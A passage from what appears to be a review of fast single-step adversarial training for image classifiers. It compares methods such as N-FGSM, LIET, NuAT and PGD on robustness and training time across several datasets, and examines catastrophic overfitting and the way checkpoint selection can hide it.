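| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| SSAT (Kim and colleagues' step length) | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |
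| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

NuAT penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, computed over a whole batch at once. NuAT and LIET both come within half a point of the best PGD result and take about 40% of its training time. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind PGD and takes 28% of the time. GradAlign is no more robust than N-FGSM here but takes almost three times as long.

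The benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, so slower methods get more training time. PGD with weight averaging takes about 70 seconds per epoch and could complete 37 epochs in the time LIET needs for 100. Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 network reached 50.7% accuracy under PGD in about 40 epochs on a fast schedule, so a shorter PGD run might lose little robustness, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

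### Harder datasets

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, some of the rankings change. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with training times for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, Tiny-ImageNet (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 2.3 |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 2.3 |
| Free | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 2.3 |
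| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 10.0 |
| LIET | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 3.2 |
| NuAT | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 4.3 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 7.9 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7.9 |

LIET keeps its rank on Tiny-ImageNet and scores 0.11 points higher than PGD, but that difference is about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. GradAlign takes longer than PGD on this dataset.

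Three single-step methods, NuAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO, are among the ten best on CIFAR-10 but take the last three places in the Tiny-ImageNet table. Pan and Yao are therefore too generous when they describe the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets.

A method can also need too much memory to be practical. FGSM-PGI, which starts from stored perturbations, nearly matches LIET on all three datasets, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needs 18.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET or PGD.

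### What weight averaging contributes

Weight averaging raises the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and takes almost no extra time. The comparison with single-step training therefore depends heavily on whether PGD training uses averaging. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 5.7 points more robust than PGD without averaging and 0.5 points less robust than PGD with it. The second comparison is fairer because LIET also uses averaging.

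Weight averaging may help some methods more than others, although Pan and Yao argue that it favours none because every method gets it. Pan calls the benchmark's score for plain FGSM "EMA-rescued", because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights collapse. The benchmark includes no single-step runs without averaging, so it doesn't show how much averaging improves the scores of N-FGSM or LIET.

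The strongest single-step methods also combine two techniques, a combination that the benchmark's PGD runs lack. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, these methods start the attack from a point other than the clean image and penalize the difference between the logits at the start and end of the attack step. The paper added both techniques to its adaptive-norm attack and trained it with the benchmark's code. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.8% to 49.6%. With the same techniques and an ordinary FGSM step, the two runs that did not collapse averaged 49.3%. The techniques therefore matter more for accuracy than the shape of the step does.

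Multi-step training might also gain from such a penalty, but the gain could be small. TRADES, a multi-step method with a similar penalty, offers a rough test. In *SORA*, TRADES was 0.3 points more robust than PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 with one network and no better with another.

### What checkpoint selection hides

After every epoch, the benchmark program runs PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The final tests use the network with the highest accuracy under this attack, so a published score can come from a network saved before a collapse.

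This happened in one of the three runs that tested the FGSM step with the two added ingredients. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The network selected from that run came from epoch 33 and scored 39.2% under AutoAttack, about ten points below the other two runs. The collapse appears in the results only as a lower average and a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

FGSM-RS has a similar average and spread in the benchmark. Two runs at 46.2% and one at 36.9% would produce exactly those figures, and 36.9% is close to plain FGSM's score, so one of the three runs probably collapsed early.

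Published results may not show a collapse that happens late in training. On CIFAR-100, adaptive-norm training without the added ingredients collapsed after the selected checkpoint, and its published accuracy is 24.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

Selecting a checkpoint this way is legitimate and takes fairly little compute. Ten attack steps on 1,000 images require about a tenth as many forward-backward passes as an epoch of single-step training on 49,000. But the resulting score is for the best checkpoint in the run, and a user who trains without such checks may end up with a much worse network. Also publishing the final epoch's accuracy, or the number of collapsed runs, would show this risk.

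Checkpoint selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed. Pan describes a selected checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The cosine similarity between its FGSM direction and a PGD perturbation was 0.055. Multiplying the selection score by this cosine would have ruled out the checkpoint.

### High scores under PGD, low scores under AutoAttack

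SSAT keeps 51.5% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points. The gap is 3.7 points for PGD training with weight averaging and about 5 for N-FGSM. SSAT would appear close to N-FGSM if the two were compared on PGD alone.

ELLE's average includes at least one failed run. If two of its three runs scored about the same, the published averages and standard deviations imply that those two reached 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the third only 3%. By the same calculation, the failed network had 47% accuracy under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20 and 37% under PGD-50, so even fifty steps missed many of the damaging perturbations that AutoAttack found.

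Which method ranks highest also depends on the attack used to test it. LIET is 1.8 points more robust than averaged PGD under PGD-50 but 0.5 points less robust under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao conclude that PGD alone may overestimate robustness.

Networks that have not collapsed tend to resist attacks on the same images. Pan ranked 500 validation images by whether each network classified them correctly under AutoAttack, and compared the rankings of 16 such networks. Their average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means complete agreement, while a collapsed network's correlation was 0.39. Ranking the images by how hard they are without an attack gave a correlation almost as high as the first, 0.79, so the agreement may mostly reflect which images are difficult in general.

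### Who tuned the methods?

Pan is the lead author of LIET and of three other methods in the benchmark, FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP. All four rank in the top seven on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods, so a neutral group might get a different ranking, even with the same code. The code and results are public, and AutoAttack comes from other researchers, which makes the scores easier to check. But the later papers discussed here reuse LIET's published scores or leave the method out, rather than retraining it.

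NuAT's poor results on the harder datasets may come from setting its penalty too high for them. When Pan trained on CIFAR-100 with a similar penalty at the strength used for CIFAR-10, his method reached only 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. It reached 27.2% after he weakened that penalty and strengthened another.

With these adjusted settings, Pan's weight-reset method has the highest single-step scores under the benchmark's protocol: 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. It beats averaged PGD on the last two datasets, by 0.3 and 0.7 points. Pan found the settings with small sweeps and reports their results as AutoAttack accuracies. If he used these test scores to choose the settings, that could account for part of such small margins.

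### A second comparison

*SORA* compares single-step and multi-step methods on six datasets and four main network designs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, at 8/255. TissueMNIST is another set of medical images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 48.2% | 1.9% |
| NuAT | 45.9% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
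| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 47.1% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 20.7% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 22.9% | 48.6% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM is 2.2 points behind PGD-10, close to the 2.7-point gap in the FastAT Benchmark. It beats PGD-2 on three of the four datasets with one fewer forward-backward pass per batch. A second step therefore doesn't always help more than adding noise to the first.

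On PathMNIST, the best single-step method is 15 points behind PGD-10. No gap this large appears on the ordinary image datasets, so a small deficit on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence of how single-step training will compare on a new kind of image. *SORA* acknowledges that multi-step training may suit users for whom computation is not a major concern.

The two comparisons give opposite results for NuAT. In the FastAT Benchmark, it does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 in *SORA*, it averages only 18.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points, but is the best single-step method on CIFAR-100, at 22.2%. A ranking from either comparison may not hold in other training settings.

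### Larger budgets and larger datasets

The FastAT Benchmark uses only one perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 over a wider range, using a WideResNet:

| Budget | Plain FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
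| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At 2/255 and 4/255, where collapse is not a danger, plain FGSM beats both methods that add noise, so protecting against collapse worsens results at these budgets. At 16/255, the adaptive norm leads N-FGSM by 3.4 points under the stronger test, compared with 12 points under PGD-50 in the same paper.

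The table has no multi-step results. An earlier comparison by de Jorge and colleagues, which tested the networks with PGD, suggests that single-step training falls further behind multi-step training at larger perturbation budgets. N-FGSM training reached 94% of the robust accuracy of PGD-10 training at 8/255 and 86% at 16/255.

On the full ImageNet dataset, newer papers mainly compare single-step methods with one another. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs. At 4/255, the adaptive norm gave 28.4% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 26.3% for N-FGSM and 25.9% for plain FGSM. The last two figures were previously published by de Jorge and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, *SORA* reports 18.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255 for its own method in a single run. Neither result measures how much robustness training with a multi-step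 attack would have added. In Shafahi and colleagues' older ImageNet experiments at 4/255, PGD-2 training was 4.5 points more robust than free training.

The FastAT Benchmark also does not test training with far more data, because it excludes extra images. Its small networks are trained on at most 100,000 images.

### Vision transformers and fine-tuning

*SORA* also trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Small, from scratch. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

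| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.0% / 21.9% | 57.0% / 8.0% |
| N-FGSM | 36.6% / 21.5% | 51.9% / 7.5% |
| SORA | 37.5% / 21.7% | 76.7% / 25.7% |
| PGD-2 | 45.7% / 22.2% | 74.3% / 43.1% |

On CIFAR-10, even plain FGSM stays robust, and all four methods score within a point of one another under AutoAttack. *SORA* takes the stable gradients in these runs as support for the view that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting, and calls for further study. But the same network reaches 73% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so the adversarially trained versions have learned rather little, which may be why they are stable.

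The PathMNIST results also suggest that transformers are not generally immune to collapse. After plain FGSM training, the transformer classified 82.4% of FGSM images correctly but only 8.0% of images under AutoAttack, the usual pattern of collapse.

Single-step training looks more dependable when the network is already robust, as in Zhao and Bagchi's fine-tuning experiments. When they retrained only the final layer, FGSM avoided collapse up to a budget of 32 pixel units, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The earlier layers stayed fixed, which could explain the result if collapse requires changes in those layers, such as the noise-sensitive filters that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found.

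Zhao and Bagchi conclude that FGSM can replace PGD in this setting without extra regularization. However, this saves computation only during fine-tuning. The initial training of the robust network usually takes the most computation, and it is also when single-step methods are most likely to collapse.
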